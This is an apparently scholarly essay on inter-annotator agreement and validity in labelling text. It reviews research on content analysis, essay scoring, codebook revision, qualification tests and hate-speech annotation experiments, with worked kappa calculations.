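Communication researchers have the same difficulty in content analysis, the systematic coding of media texts. *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* (Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier, 2023) explains how the field came to use agreement as a stand-in for validity. The paper cites Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha statistic and in 1980 described validity in terms of "empirical truth". Researchers can't observe that truth directly, so they infer it from coders' consistency, but alpha only compares coders with each other.

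They also draw on a 1999 paper by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein about latent content, the meaning that coders have to infer. In what the paper calls pattern content, any coder could find an objective pattern from the text's symbols and cues. Projective content depends more on coders' own interpretation, so one may judge a comment uncivil where another finds it merely impolite.

Moral labels seem to depend both on cues in the text and on what readers project onto it. A post that calls a law cruel to children has cues for harm that most readers would find, while the abortion post invites readers to project. Agreement is better evidence of validity in the first case, because annotators can find the cues in the text independently. In the second, they may agree because they already shared the same schemas, which Potter and Levine-Donnerstein call "interpretative congruence".

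To measure what shared errors do, Oschatz and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 documents, a fifth of which truly contained the concept. Each document had three characteristics related to the truth, and five simulated coders judged the document from those characteristics. The coders made one of three types of error:

- Random errors, such as occasional lapses of attention.
- Individual systematic errors, where each coder gave some characteristics too much or too little weight, but different coders erred in different directions.
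- Joint systematic errors, where the coders' biases ran in the same direction.

In the split above, joint systematic errors belong to R and the others to E. The team simulated each type of error at 21 levels, 1,000 times per level, for 63,000 runs in total. In each run they compared alpha with an F1 score against the simulated truth. F1 combines the share of yes labels that are correct with the share of true cases that are labeled yes, and a perfect score is 1.

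Coders who shared systematic errors could still reach acceptable alphas, but their F1 was lower at every level of alpha. Surprisingly, coders with individual systematic errors had a higher F1 than coders with random errors at the same alpha, because their biases partly cancelled out across the group. This is a reason to be careful about training away personal differences, even in a project that treats them as error, because several coders with different biases may distort the labels less than several who share one.

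The team then simulated training a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) on the labels. They compared its predictions with other labels from the same coders, which is all that most real projects can do, and with the true labels. They assembled the training data in three ways, using one coder per document, the majority label, or only the documents on which every coder agreed.

Of the three methods, keeping only the unanimous documents was the worst. With joint systematic errors and an alpha of .4, the observed F1 was on average .15 to .2 higher than the true one, and in extreme runs about .5 higher. Oschatz and colleagues suspect this happens because only simple and indisputable documents remain, so the software is never tested on difficult ones. The other two methods tended to underestimate performance slightly, which is much safer.

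They recommend an alpha of at least .8 before the main coding starts. This is a sensible precaution against random error, but their own results show that it does not protect against joint error. To reduce biases, they suggest hiding each post's source from coders and, if the coders may share political leanings, adding others with offsetting leanings. This could help with biases that coders bring to the project, but it would do little about a bad rule in the codebook, because the new coders would learn the rule too.

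Oschatz and colleagues list missing definitions and insufficient training among the causes of joint error, so a codebook can remove a shared misconception as well as create one. Because they chose the errors in their simulation, the results show that joint errors can pass a reliability check, but not how often this happens with real coders. The concept was also always present in 20 per cent of the documents, and most moral labels are rarer than that.

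### Essay scoring before and after training

Examiners had to choose between untrained judgement and trained agreement long before annotators of tweets did. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen from 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They imposed no common standard because they wanted to see the differences of opinion that exist in ordinary grading.

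Readers could choose from nine grades, and 94 per cent of the papers received at least seven different ones. No paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was .31. Sharing a profession did not increase agreement much, since readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation to random error or individual readers' preferences, which together make up E. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. These schools don't fit neatly into the three-part split, because a standard that ten readers share and the other 43 reject is neither common to everyone nor peculiar to one person. If an examination board trained all its readers in one school's standards,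 that school's preferences would become part of everyone's scores. Whether this added to C or to R would depend on whether the school was right about good writing.

Essay grades can be dependable even when the correlation between two readers is .31. If this correlation holds for every pair of readers, the average of two readers' grades has a reliability of about .47, and the average of ten has a reliability of about .82. But few examination boards could pay ten people to read every essay, so many instead trained a few readers with scoring guides and sample essays.

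Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 raters, half of them experienced, for a placement exam in English as a second language at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before and after training, each rated some of a set of 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed this gap and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. She concluded that training is better at making raters' scores predictable than at making raters give identical scores. Within E, training probably removed more of the slips than of the personal differences.

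Accounts of her earlier work conflict. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 1994 study of hers as finding no improvement in rater agreement. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, reports that in 1994 she found higher reliability because raters came to share a better understanding of the scale's terms. Lumley cites two of her 1994 works, so the two accounts may concern different ones.

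Lumley studied what trained raters do when they agree. The Australian government used an English test, the STEP, to help decide whether certain asylum seekers could settle under a special visa. Lumley had four experienced, reliable raters, from the test's 65 accredited raters, talk through their thinking as they scored 24 texts in four categories. He chose texts from candidates whose earlier scores had been surprising, so the texts were harder than usual. Even so, correlations between pairs of raters ranged from .71 to .91.

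That is far above .31, but training can't explain all of the difference. The four raters were native English speakers aged 35 to 43, with postgraduate qualifications and at least ten years of teaching English as a second language. Correlations also don't reflect constant differences in severity. If one rater gave every text one grade less than another did, their scores would still correlate perfectly. The STEP programme estimated each rater's severity and adjusted candidates' scores for it.

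The recordings showed that all four raters followed much the same procedure. They formed an intuitive impression of a text on first reading, then had to reconcile it with the specific features of the text and the wording of the scale. They developed strategies for cases the scale did not cover. They tried to stay close to the scale, but the first impression still influenced them heavily. Lumley concluded that the relationship between the contents of the scale and the quality of the texts "remains obscure", despite the consistent scores. Annotators using a moral codebook might likewise agree on a fairness label by intuition and then find a rule to fit it. The label could still be right, but the written rule would be a poor guide to what the label means.

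Charney had raised a more basic objection in 1984. In Lumley's summary, she argued that training, peer pressure, monitoring and speed help make essay scores reliable, while raters' tiredness, personal criteria and thoughtful responses make them less so. She concluded that raters have to read quickly and superficially to agree. Tiredness and thoughtfulness both count as error, so a programme that aims to reduce error has a reason to discourage both. Lumley notes, however, that Huot found evidence in 1993 that a thoughtful response doesn't necessarily reduce reliability.

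Some teachers of writing go further and say that training gets readers to stop reading as they normally would. On this view, agreement among trained readers shows how people value a text under artificial conditions, not how real readers value it. Their opponents reply that there is no natural reader, because untrained people also follow conventions, ones too familiar to notice. Both sides have a point, and they disagree in effect about the size of R in the untrained row of the table. An average of many untrained readers is hard to beat if they share few prejudices, but if they share a lot, a good scoring guide may be the only way to correct them.

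Lumley favored keeping training because he concluded that rating needs such constraints to produce reliable measurement. An applicant whose visa depended on the STEP would have had good reason to object if the result had varied with the rater.

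## How codebooks, calibration and qualification tests raise agreement

A team can raise agreement on moral labels by rewriting its definitions, changing what counts as one item, having its annotators talk to each other, retesting them, or replacing some of them. Kappa sometimes rises because annotators who had misunderstood the task now understand it, and sometimes because the team has decided a question on which the annotators still disagree.

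### Five sources of disagreement

To separate the two, a team has to know why its annotators disagreed. In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America, nine of whom had both managed annotation projects and labelled data themselves. From the interviews and their literature review, they identified the four causes introduced earlier (error, ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity) and a fifth, identity, which applies when the wrong kind of annotator gave the answer. For example, an AI-generated rating is an identity problem in a project meant to record human preferences, even if the rating is sensible.

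The remedy depends on the cause of disagreement. A team can retrain annotators who make errors, give them feedback or remove them, but it can only remove annotators with identity problems. If the data lack necessary information, the team can prepare the data differently or filter them. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions or revised categories for both ambiguity and subjectivity.

Adding a sentence to the codebook has different effects depending on why annotators disagree. If the instruction was ambiguous, the new sentence clarifies what the team wants. If the answer depends on the annotators' values, the sentence overrides those values. Kappa rises in both cases, and the edit looks the same in the codebook's revision history.

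Harvey and colleagues suggest it would help to have annotators relabel the same items later and to let them mark an item as impossible to label. Teams seldom do the relabelling. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of NLP research.

### Narrower definitions

Two annotators might disagree about whether to mark fairness in this post: "Why does my neighbour get the same pension as me when I paid in for forty years?" One takes fairness to mean equal treatment, which the writer objects to, and leaves it blank. The other sees a complaint about unjust shares and marks it.

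The team could define fairness as any complaint that somebody's share is unjust, whatever the writer thinks a just share would be. If the team meant this all along, the new definition clears up a confusion. The team could instead limit fairness to posts that ask for equal treatment. Agreement on this post would be just as high, but the fairness label would leave out writers who think rewards should match contributions, which could change the result of a comparison between left-wing and right-wing posts.

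Making a definition more precise can also broaden what it covers. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) labelled 470 texts from news sites and Reddit. They started from Link and Phelan's definition of stigma, which requires labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination to occur together. Their decision rule asks annotators to mark stigma if a text contains any one of five things, such as a slur or a negative trait attributed to people with a condition. This is reasonable because a short post could hardly show all the elements at once, but annotators who apply the rule perfectly are agreeing about something broader than Link and Phelan's concept.

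### Default rules

Many codebooks tell annotators what to do when they can't decide, for example "when in doubt, leave it blank". Suppose two annotators label 100 posts for purity. Both clearly see it in 10 posts and clearly don't in 70. They are unsure about the other 20, and each says yes to a random half of them. They agree on about 90 posts, each says yes to 20 in total, and kappa is about 0.69. If both instead follow the rule and leave the unsure posts blank, kappa is 1.00.

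If half of the doubtful posts express purity, the labels miss 10 of the 20 purity posts. The opposite rule, "when in doubt, mark it", would also give a kappa of 1.00, but it would mark 30 posts, 10 of them wrongly. Leaving doubtful posts blank changes the meaning of a blank from "no" to "no or unsure". This matters most when comparing communities, because one that expresses purity indirectly will appear to care about it less than one that uses words like "sacred".

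A default removes confusion when annotators see the same thing in a post but differ in how readily they mark it. If one marks every hint of purity and another marks only the cases they are sure of, a shared threshold makes their labels comparable. Letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label would serve the same purpose and keep the uncertain cases visible.

Some defaults are harder to spot. Baes and colleagues had annotators record whether a text expresses stigma or describes somebody's experience of it, and told them to always choose "both" for self-stigma, where writers stigmatize themselves. The final dataset has 24 texts with self-stigma and 23 marked "both", so the rule probably accounts for nearly all of the "both" labels. Annotators who agree that a text contains self-stigma then also agree on "both" without having to consider whether the text expresses stigma or describes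 an experience of it.

The order of questions can work as a default too. Bolognesi, Pilgram and van den Heerik (2016), in *Reliability in content analysis*, sorted the features that people list for a concept, such as "four wheels" for a car, into types. They gave annotators a flowchart that asked about broad types before narrow ones and common types before rare ones. If a moral codebook's flowchart asked about harm first and allowed one answer, annotators would label a post condemning a cruel and dishonest landlord as harm every time, even though the flowchart hadn't helped them see which concern matters more to the writer.

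### Anchoring examples

Examples show annotators how to apply a definition. The post about wanting to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is cute is a good example, since anyone who had labelled it as harm would see the mistake after reading the explanation. Using the abortion post as an example of "purity" would raise agreement just as effectively, because annotators would copy the label onto similar posts. But no explanation could show that the label is right, since the post doesn't contain the information needed to decide.

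Annotators can also learn unintended rules from examples. If every example of purity contains the word "sacred", they may start looking for the word. Three of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described annotators relying on such shortcuts. Bolognesi and colleagues added counterexamples to their codebook, which makes sense for moral labels as well. For instance, a post about a football club's "sacred turf" would show annotators that the word alone doesn't indicate purity.

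In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). The team discouraged them from explaining their scores because it wanted them to judge each text as a whole rather than look for familiar cues such as subjective adjectives. One annotator said in an interview afterwards that they had started with the adjectives anyway. Annotators without a codebook still make their own rules, which are less likely to match each other's.

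### Larger units of text

When a post is too short to interpret on its own, more text might help annotators, but a better definition won't. In *SPOT*, Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2025) studied comments that interrupt or challenge an online discussion. Under a Facebook link claiming that French identity cards would soon state the holder's religion, one person commented "This is completely absurd!" Read alone, this looks like a challenge to the claim, but the thread shows that the commenter believed it and was angry at the government. The annotators had to open the link, read the post and check the neighbouring comments before labelling, and three of them reached an alpha of about 0.80 on 500 comments.

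This improves annotators' understanding, and each label still applies to a single comment. Seeing the writer's other posts could similarly help annotators understand the abortion post. But their labels would then measure what the writer meant, and a researcher studying how strangers react to the post might prefer the ambiguity.

Teams can also try to raise agreement by labelling a larger stretch of text as one item. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone who had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, including references to a woman's sexual behaviour. Interruptions made it hard to code sentence by sentence, so the team enlarged the unit, expecting this to raise agreement. An exchange that mentioned three times that a woman wanted sex then received only one code. The interviewee regretted losing the repetition, because hearing a claim five times is likely to affect a listener more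 than hearing it once.

Labelling whole exchanges instead of single references can raise agreement substantially. Suppose each annotator independently notices any reference 70 per cent of the time. On a single reference, two annotators agree 58 per cent of the time, because both notice it in 49 per cent of cases and both miss it in 9. If an exchange contains three references, each annotator notices at least one 97 per cent of the time, so they agree about the exchange roughly 95 per cent of the time, though they are no more attentive than before. The labels are now better for determining whether an exchange stereotypes the woman, but they don't record how often it does so. Likewise, a team that labelled whole threads about a strike for fairness would lose track of who raised it and how many people joined in.

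### Dropped categories and dropped posts

Bolognesi and colleagues began with a published list of 19 categories and no training, and reached an alpha of .36. They blamed the number of categories, the overlaps between them and the lack of structure. One coder often used a category that another seldom chose. On a new batch, using only the four broad categories of a different scheme, they reached an alpha of .76.

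They then held five weekly sessions of about two and a half hours. They merged categories they could not tell apart, such as external components, internal components and materials, and dropped one that another already covered. They also wrote the examples and the flowchart. On new data, their agreement was .84 with 20 narrow categories, up from .36, so having fewer categories can't explain the whole improvement.

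Merging two categories removes confusion when they differ only in name. Merging loyalty and authority would also produce agreement when annotators split over which one a post condemning a flag-burning soldier is about. The merged label would be enough for a study of how often people express moral concerns of any kind, but not for a test of whether loyalty and authority have different political audiences.

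Dropping posts is riskier because it removes evidence that the concept has unclear boundaries. It is defensible for posts that no one can interpret, if the team reports how many it dropped. Otherwise, a high kappa applies only to the posts on which people already agreed, and software trained on them will seem to perform better than it does, as Oschatz and colleagues found in their simulation.

### Discussion and relabelling

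Discussion helps most when one annotator knows something that the others missed. For example, only readers who know the story of Judas will recognise "Thirty pieces of silver for the senator" as an accusation of betrayal. An annotator who hears the explanation will change her label because she now understands the post. Discussion helps less when annotators all understand the post but disagree about its label. If some label "Taxation is theft" as cheating and others as subversion, an hour's discussion may only lead them to adopt the view of the most senior or most persistent person in the room.

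In *Intercoder Agreement in Analysis of Responses to Open-Ended Interview Questions*, Carey, Morgan and Oxtoby report that a calibration round raised agreement between two coders. The coders separately labelled 320 passages from 51 Vietnamese refugees' answers to questions about tuberculosis. Their codebook had 171 codes, each for one belief, such as that smoking causes the disease. The team counted a match only if both coders had chosen exactly the same set of codes, and they matched on 45.0 per cent of passages. They then discussed their disagreements and corrected the duplicate codes, vague definitions and overlapping codes they found. When they relabelled the same passages, they matched on 88.1 per cent. Kappa was 1.00 for 126 of the 152 codes for which the team could calculate it.

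Some of this improvement is clearly real. When two codes describe the same belief, coders can choose different codes even if they interpret a passage the same way, and deleting one code removes that disagreement without losing any information. But the second test reused passages that the coders had already discussed, a practice that Conry-Murray and colleagues warn against. The perfect kappas also rest on very little data, about five passages per code, with an average of 2.4 codes per passage.

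Relabelling can raise agreement even without discussion between annotators. Four months after the first round, Gailit and colleagues asked their three annotators to score 250 of the Estonian texts again, and two did so. In the first round, the correlations between pairs of annotators on these texts were all about .24 or lower, and two of the three are negative in the published table. In the second round, the two returning annotators' scores correlated at .68. The team reported no training, discussion or new rules between the rounds, and did not tell the annotators that they had disagreed on most of the texts. Both annotators recognised some of the texts but did not remember their scores.

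Most of the rise probably comes from how the team chose the texts. It had picked 220 of the 250 because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those gaps would have come from a passing mood or a misreading, which is unlikely to recur on the same text. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators' original scores correlated at .63, so .68 looks like a return to their usual level. A fourth annotator scored everything later, and those scores correlated at only about .40 to .42 with the pair's new scores on the selected texts. This suggests the texts were still hard and the pair's agreement did not fully extend to another annotator.

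Moral annotation teams sometimes discuss and relabel the posts that caused the most disagreement. Because those posts were selected for low agreement, agreement on them would probably rise even if the discussion had been useless.

| Study | Agreement before and after | Annotators | Items | Change in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues | 45% → 88% identical sets of codes | Same two | Same 320 passages | Discussion, corrected codebook |
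| Gailit and colleagues | Correlation of at most .24 → .68 | Two of the original three | Same 250 texts, mostly chosen for disagreement | Four months |
| Bolognesi and colleagues | Alpha .36 → .84 | Same three | New batch | New categories, training, examples, flowchart |
| Baes and colleagues | AC1 .62 → .22 | Two of the original three | New texts | Explicit decision rule, new annotator |

None of these studies had a comparison group. To find out what a codebook revision adds, a team would need some annotators to relabel with the new version and others with the old one, preferably on posts neither group had discussed. Bolognesi and colleagues came closest by giving their finished materials to three postgraduates who had never done such work. They reached .81 on the narrow categories, against .84 for annotators who had attended all the training. The written materials evidently worked without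 the sessions, but nobody tested novices without the flowchart, or with only the definitions.

In the stigma study, agreement fell after the team introduced its explicit rule. Baes and colleagues attributed the fall to the new annotator, who marked stigma in 66.7 per cent of texts, while the two returning annotators marked it in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The returning pair's agreement barely changed, from .52 to .49 on AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but drops less when a label is rare.

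Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published rates for that round, is only about .23 for the returning pair, and about .19 and .24 for the newcomer with each of them. By this measure, the newcomer agreed with them about as poorly as they agreed with each other. The returning pair's higher AC1 is due in large part to how often both of them said no. The rule, the newcomer and a new set of texts were all introduced in the same round, so the figures can't show whether the rule helped, hurt or had no effect.

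### Testing until the threshold is met

Campbell, Quincy and colleagues recommend that people who code interviews standardise the units of text first and then improve the coding scheme until agreement is acceptable. This is sensible if each revision fixes a real problem, but a team that keeps testing until it passes may eventually pass by luck, even if its revisions do nothing.

Suppose two annotators' true kappa for fairness is .65, the team's threshold is .70, and each test uses 100 new posts, 30 per cent of which express fairness. Because samples vary, the annotators have a little over a one in four chance of scoring .70 or more on any single test. If the team allows up to five tests, they have about a four in five chance of passing at least one, and the team would publish the passing score. Requiring two passes in a row, as Conry-Murray and colleagues suggest for practice rounds, is a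 much better safeguard, since these annotators would pass any two given tests only about 7 per cent of the time. Better still, the team could freeze the codebook and report one final test on new posts, whatever the result.

Harvey and colleagues' interviews suggest why teams may not do this. One interviewee described a gap between "what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

Passing an agreement test can also lead a team to stop checking its labels. In Carey and colleagues' study, the senior author resolved the remaining differences in the 320 passages and then coded the other 1,312 alone. In the study of Facebook comments, one of the lead authors labelled all 43,305, and those labels became the final ones. In both cases the agreement statistic describes a small sample, but one person's judgement determined most of the data. The statistic will not change if that person drifts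 away from the codebook halfway through.

### Removing annotators who fail

A qualification test can raise agreement without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a team has 100 posts to label for fairness. All annotators say yes to 25 of them and no to another 25. The remaining 50 are contested, with 60 per cent of annotators saying yes to all of them and 40 per cent saying no to all of them.

Two annotators chosen at random agree on every clear post. On a contested post, they agree if both belong to the 60 per cent (0.36) or both to the 40 per cent (0.16), so 52 per cent of the time. Overall, observed agreement (Po) is 0.76. The average annotator says yes to 55 posts, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.52.

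The team now writes a qualification test that includes some contested posts and counts the majority's answers as correct. The 40 per cent fail and leave. Everyone who remains agrees on all 100 posts, so kappa is 1.00, although nobody has changed their mind.

| What the team does | Annotators who remain | Posts marked as fairness | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | All | 55 of 100, on average | 0.52 |
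| Test with the majority's answers | 60% | 75 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Test with the minority's answers | 40% | 25 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Test with clear posts only | All | 55 of 100, on average | 0.52 |
| No test, contested posts dropped | All | 25 of 50 | 1.00 |

A team that preferred the minority's reading would get the same perfect kappa with the opposite label on half of its posts. Testing for the majority's reading raises the average annotator's accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent if the majority is right about the contested posts, but lowers it from 70 to 50 per cent if the minority is right.

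The example assumes that people hold steady views. If every annotator instead answered contested posts at random, with a 60 per cent chance of saying yes to each, kappa would again start at 0.52. A test with five contested posts would pass only the 8 per cent or so who matched all five answers by chance, and they would still disagree as much as before. A large rise in kappa after selection therefore suggests that the rejected annotators had consistent views, which makes removing them more troubling in a project meant to measure what people see in a post.

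Some applicants fail qualification tests because they rush, skip the instructions or let software answer for them, and removing them improves the labels. Their pattern of mistakes usually distinguishes them from applicants who hold minority views. On a test with five clear posts and five contested ones, a person who clicks at random and a thoughtful member of the minority may both score five out of ten, but the random clicker will miss some of the clear posts, while the dissenter will miss only the contested ones.

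Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, even though widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions or the items are flawed. New workers with the same instructions would disagree in the same way, unless the team kept rejecting people until only one reading was left. A team can check for such flaws by keeping the answers of everyone who fails the qualification test. If most of them gave the same answers to the same questions, they probably read those posts differently from the team, which should recheck the answers it marked as correct.

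## Experiments that change the instructions

The before-and-after studies of calibration had no comparison group, so they could not isolate the effect of the instructions. Researchers can isolate it by giving separate groups the same posts with different instructions and comparing their labels.

### Detailed guidelines against a short definition

Röttger and colleagues ran such an experiment on hate speech. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

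- The personal-view group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had to ignore how other people might see the post.
- The guideline group answered the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They had a link to detailed guidelines and a request to set their own feelings aside.
- The short-definition group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a one-sentence definition. A post counted as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or people because they belonged to one.

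| Group | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share of "hateful" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 21% or 79% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 17% or 83% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 20% or 80% |

Twenty annotators labeling the same tweet form 190 pairs. The personal-view group's figure is about what would result if three annotators disagreed with the other 17 on every tweet. The guideline group's figure would result if one annotator disagreed with the other 19 on about six tweets in ten, and all 20 agreed on the rest.

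The guideline group did not agree just because they were asked about criteria instead of feelings, or because they had a definition of some kind. The short-definition group had both the same question and a definition, and they agreed no better than people giving their personal views. They also tended to disagree about the same tweets as the personal-view group. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. Some may instead have tried to apply the definition but differed over what counts as "abusive", which would produce much the same result.

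The control is slightly imperfect. The two groups given the criteria question differ in more than the guidelines, because in the published prompts only the guideline group has the sentence about setting feelings aside. It would be surprising if that sentence alone raised kappa by 0.6, but it may have contributed. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the guidelines raised agreement, since nobody labelled the tweets with only the examples or only the decision rules.

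The guideline group had no training sessions, discussion or qualification test. A document was enough to produce high agreement among people hired online for a one-off task, whereas months of training barely changed agreement in studies of moral foundations.

The choice of tweets may explain part of that contrast. Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which the three original annotators had split two to one, taken from a collection of about 25,000 that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. That collection has 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech, 19,190 labelled as offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 labelled as neither, according to Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Most of the non-hateful tweets in the experiment were therefore probably offensive, so the annotators mainly had to separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones.

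People seem to disagree most at that boundary. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6 per cent of all annotator disagreement in HateXplain, another hate speech dataset, was between "hateful" and "offensive". Baes and colleagues' stigma annotators showed a similar pattern on a small scale. They agreed well about which domain the stigma concerned (an AC1 of .82) on the texts that all of them had marked as stigma.

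A written rule can settle a dispute about a threshold. For example, a tweet that uses a sexist slur against one particular woman is abusive, but the short definition leaves open whether it targets her for being a woman. A detailed guideline could answer that in one line, and everyone who read the line would give the same answer.

The selection also means that 0.78 isn't the kappa to expect on ordinary tweets from the collection. Hate speech makes up about 6 per cent of them, and kappa tends to fall when a label is rare. But ordinary tweets are less contested than these 200, which would raise agreement.

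### Which tweets did each group mark?

Röttger and colleagues report how often annotators agreed but not how many tweets each group marked as hateful. The two agreement figures narrow that share to two possible values. For the personal-view group, raw agreement was 0.739 and chance-corrected agreement was 0.20, so chance agreement must be (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.67. Two annotators who each mark a share p of tweets as hateful agree by chance with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.67 when p is about 0.21 or about 0.79. The formula gives the same result for both values, so the last column of the table lists two figures in each row.

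If all three groups are on the same side, they applied the label at nearly the same rate, and the guidelines changed agreement greatly but the total only a little. In either case, the totals differ from those of the original annotators, whose majority vote marked exactly half of these tweets as hateful. Those annotators were different people using a different definition, so we can't attribute the gap to the instructions alone.

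Two groups can mark the same number of tweets as hateful but choose different ones. Suppose the guideline group marked 34 of the 200 tweets. If most of the personal-view group also found those tweets hateful, the guidelines sharpened an idea that people already shared. If only two or three people in the personal-view group marked some of them, the guidelines replaced that idea with another one. The guideline group's kappa would be 0.78 in either case. The team has released the guidelines and the labels of all 60 people in a public repository called *annotation paradigms*, so anyone can make this comparison.

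The comparison would show how far the detailed rule departs from ordinary opinion, but not whether the rule captures hatefulness. Röttger and colleagues don't claim that it does. They use the experiment to illustrate that guidelines can get annotators to apply a specified belief, and the illustration is convincing.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) also compares labels on tweets from the Davidson collection, made with and without specific criteria. Agreement was higher with the criteria, but this alone does not support the paper's conclusion that prescriptive annotation is more appropriate for the task.

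### A platform's definition

An earlier experiment found that a short definition does little for agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Six researchers who knew the published definitions of hate speech divided up the tweets, with two people labeling each one, and reached an alpha of only .38. In group discussions afterwards, they pointed to ambiguity in the definitions and differences in personal background as possible reasons.

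The team then asked 56 internet users about 20 of these tweets. Each person judged whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. A random 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha was between .18 and .29 for every question in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

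The definition changed people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6 per cent of the tweets, against 17.6 per cent for those who didn't. They also called fewer tweets hate speech (32.6 per cent against 40.3), though the sample was so small that this difference could easily be chance. Their answers on hate speech and banning differed in only 18 of 500 cases. People without the definition would have left up more than half of the tweets they considered hate speech.

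Ross and colleagues think that participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition, but participants may not have changed their opinions at all. Twitter's text is a prohibition, beginning "You may not promote violence against", and someone who has just read it could reasonably take the question about banning to mean "does this break the rule above?" The short text nearly doubled the share of tweets that participants said should be banned, and a team monitoring only alpha would have missed the change.

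The share of people who saw hate speech in each of the 20 tweets correlated at .895 between the two groups, and Ross and colleagues conclude that both sets of answers measured the same underlying construct. The correlation is about as high as it could be. If alpha was around .25, the average answer of 25 people has a reliability of about .89 and that of 31 people about .91, so the averages of two groups answering the same question should correlate at about .90. The definition apparently did not change how the tweets ranked. But 20 tweets is a small sample, and a prejudice that both groups shared would also have produced a high correlation.

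### Information about the speaker

Sap and colleagues gave annotators information that was missing from the tweets. They had found that labels in two large Twitter datasets were related to dialect. In the Davidson dataset, tweets whose vocabulary was closer to African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of .42). Some of those tweets contain words that speakers of the dialect use harmlessly. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means only "I saw him yesterday", but a widely used automated tool rates the first sentence as far more toxic.

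The team had online workers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Five workers labeled each tweet in each condition, and no worker took part in more than one condition. The 110 control workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw a computer's estimate of the tweet's dialect and were told that dialect is a clue to the writer's race. The remaining 81 saw the tweet with an estimate of the writer's race, such as "likely Black/African American". All the workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

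| Answered "yes" for tweets in African American English | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 per cent. The natural explanation is that the workers lacked information they needed, as with the abortion post, and labelled the tweets better once they had it.

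But the team also told workers in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and those it told about race saw worked examples in which such tweets were marked as not toxic. Some workers may simply have applied this advice to what they knew about the writer. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three-quarters of them were white. Another group that learned the writer's likely race but didn't get the advice would have helped to separate these explanations.

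The paper doesn't give agreement for each condition, so it is unclear whether the extra information also made the workers more consistent. Over the whole task, kappa was .48 for "offensive to anyone" and .30 for "offensive to me", but raw agreement was almost equal, at 76 and 74 per cent. Much of the difference in kappa probably arises because workers rated fewer tweets as offensive to themselves, so the difference is weak evidence that people agree more about others' reactions than about their own.

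Sap and colleagues have better grounds than most for saying which labels are right, because they can appeal to how speakers of the dialect understand the words. But those speakers may disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that agreement is low even within those communities. It also argues that sorting annotators into insiders and outsiders misses the differences among insiders. If so, a team that consulted the right community would still have to decide how to handle disagreement among its members.

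### Spotting a feature and judging a violation

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that many teams would regard as safe. The team asks people about the facts that a rule mentions, then applies the rule itself to infer whether those people think an item breaks it.

The researchers invented four codes, each with three forbidden features. A school meal, for instance, broke the code if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The other codes covered office clothing, dogs in a block of flats, and comments on a discussion forum. The forum code forbade threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion.

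For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments and had 20 online workers label each item in each condition. In one condition, workers never saw the code and only marked whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of them. In the other condition, workers read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgement. In principle, both methods should give the same answer.

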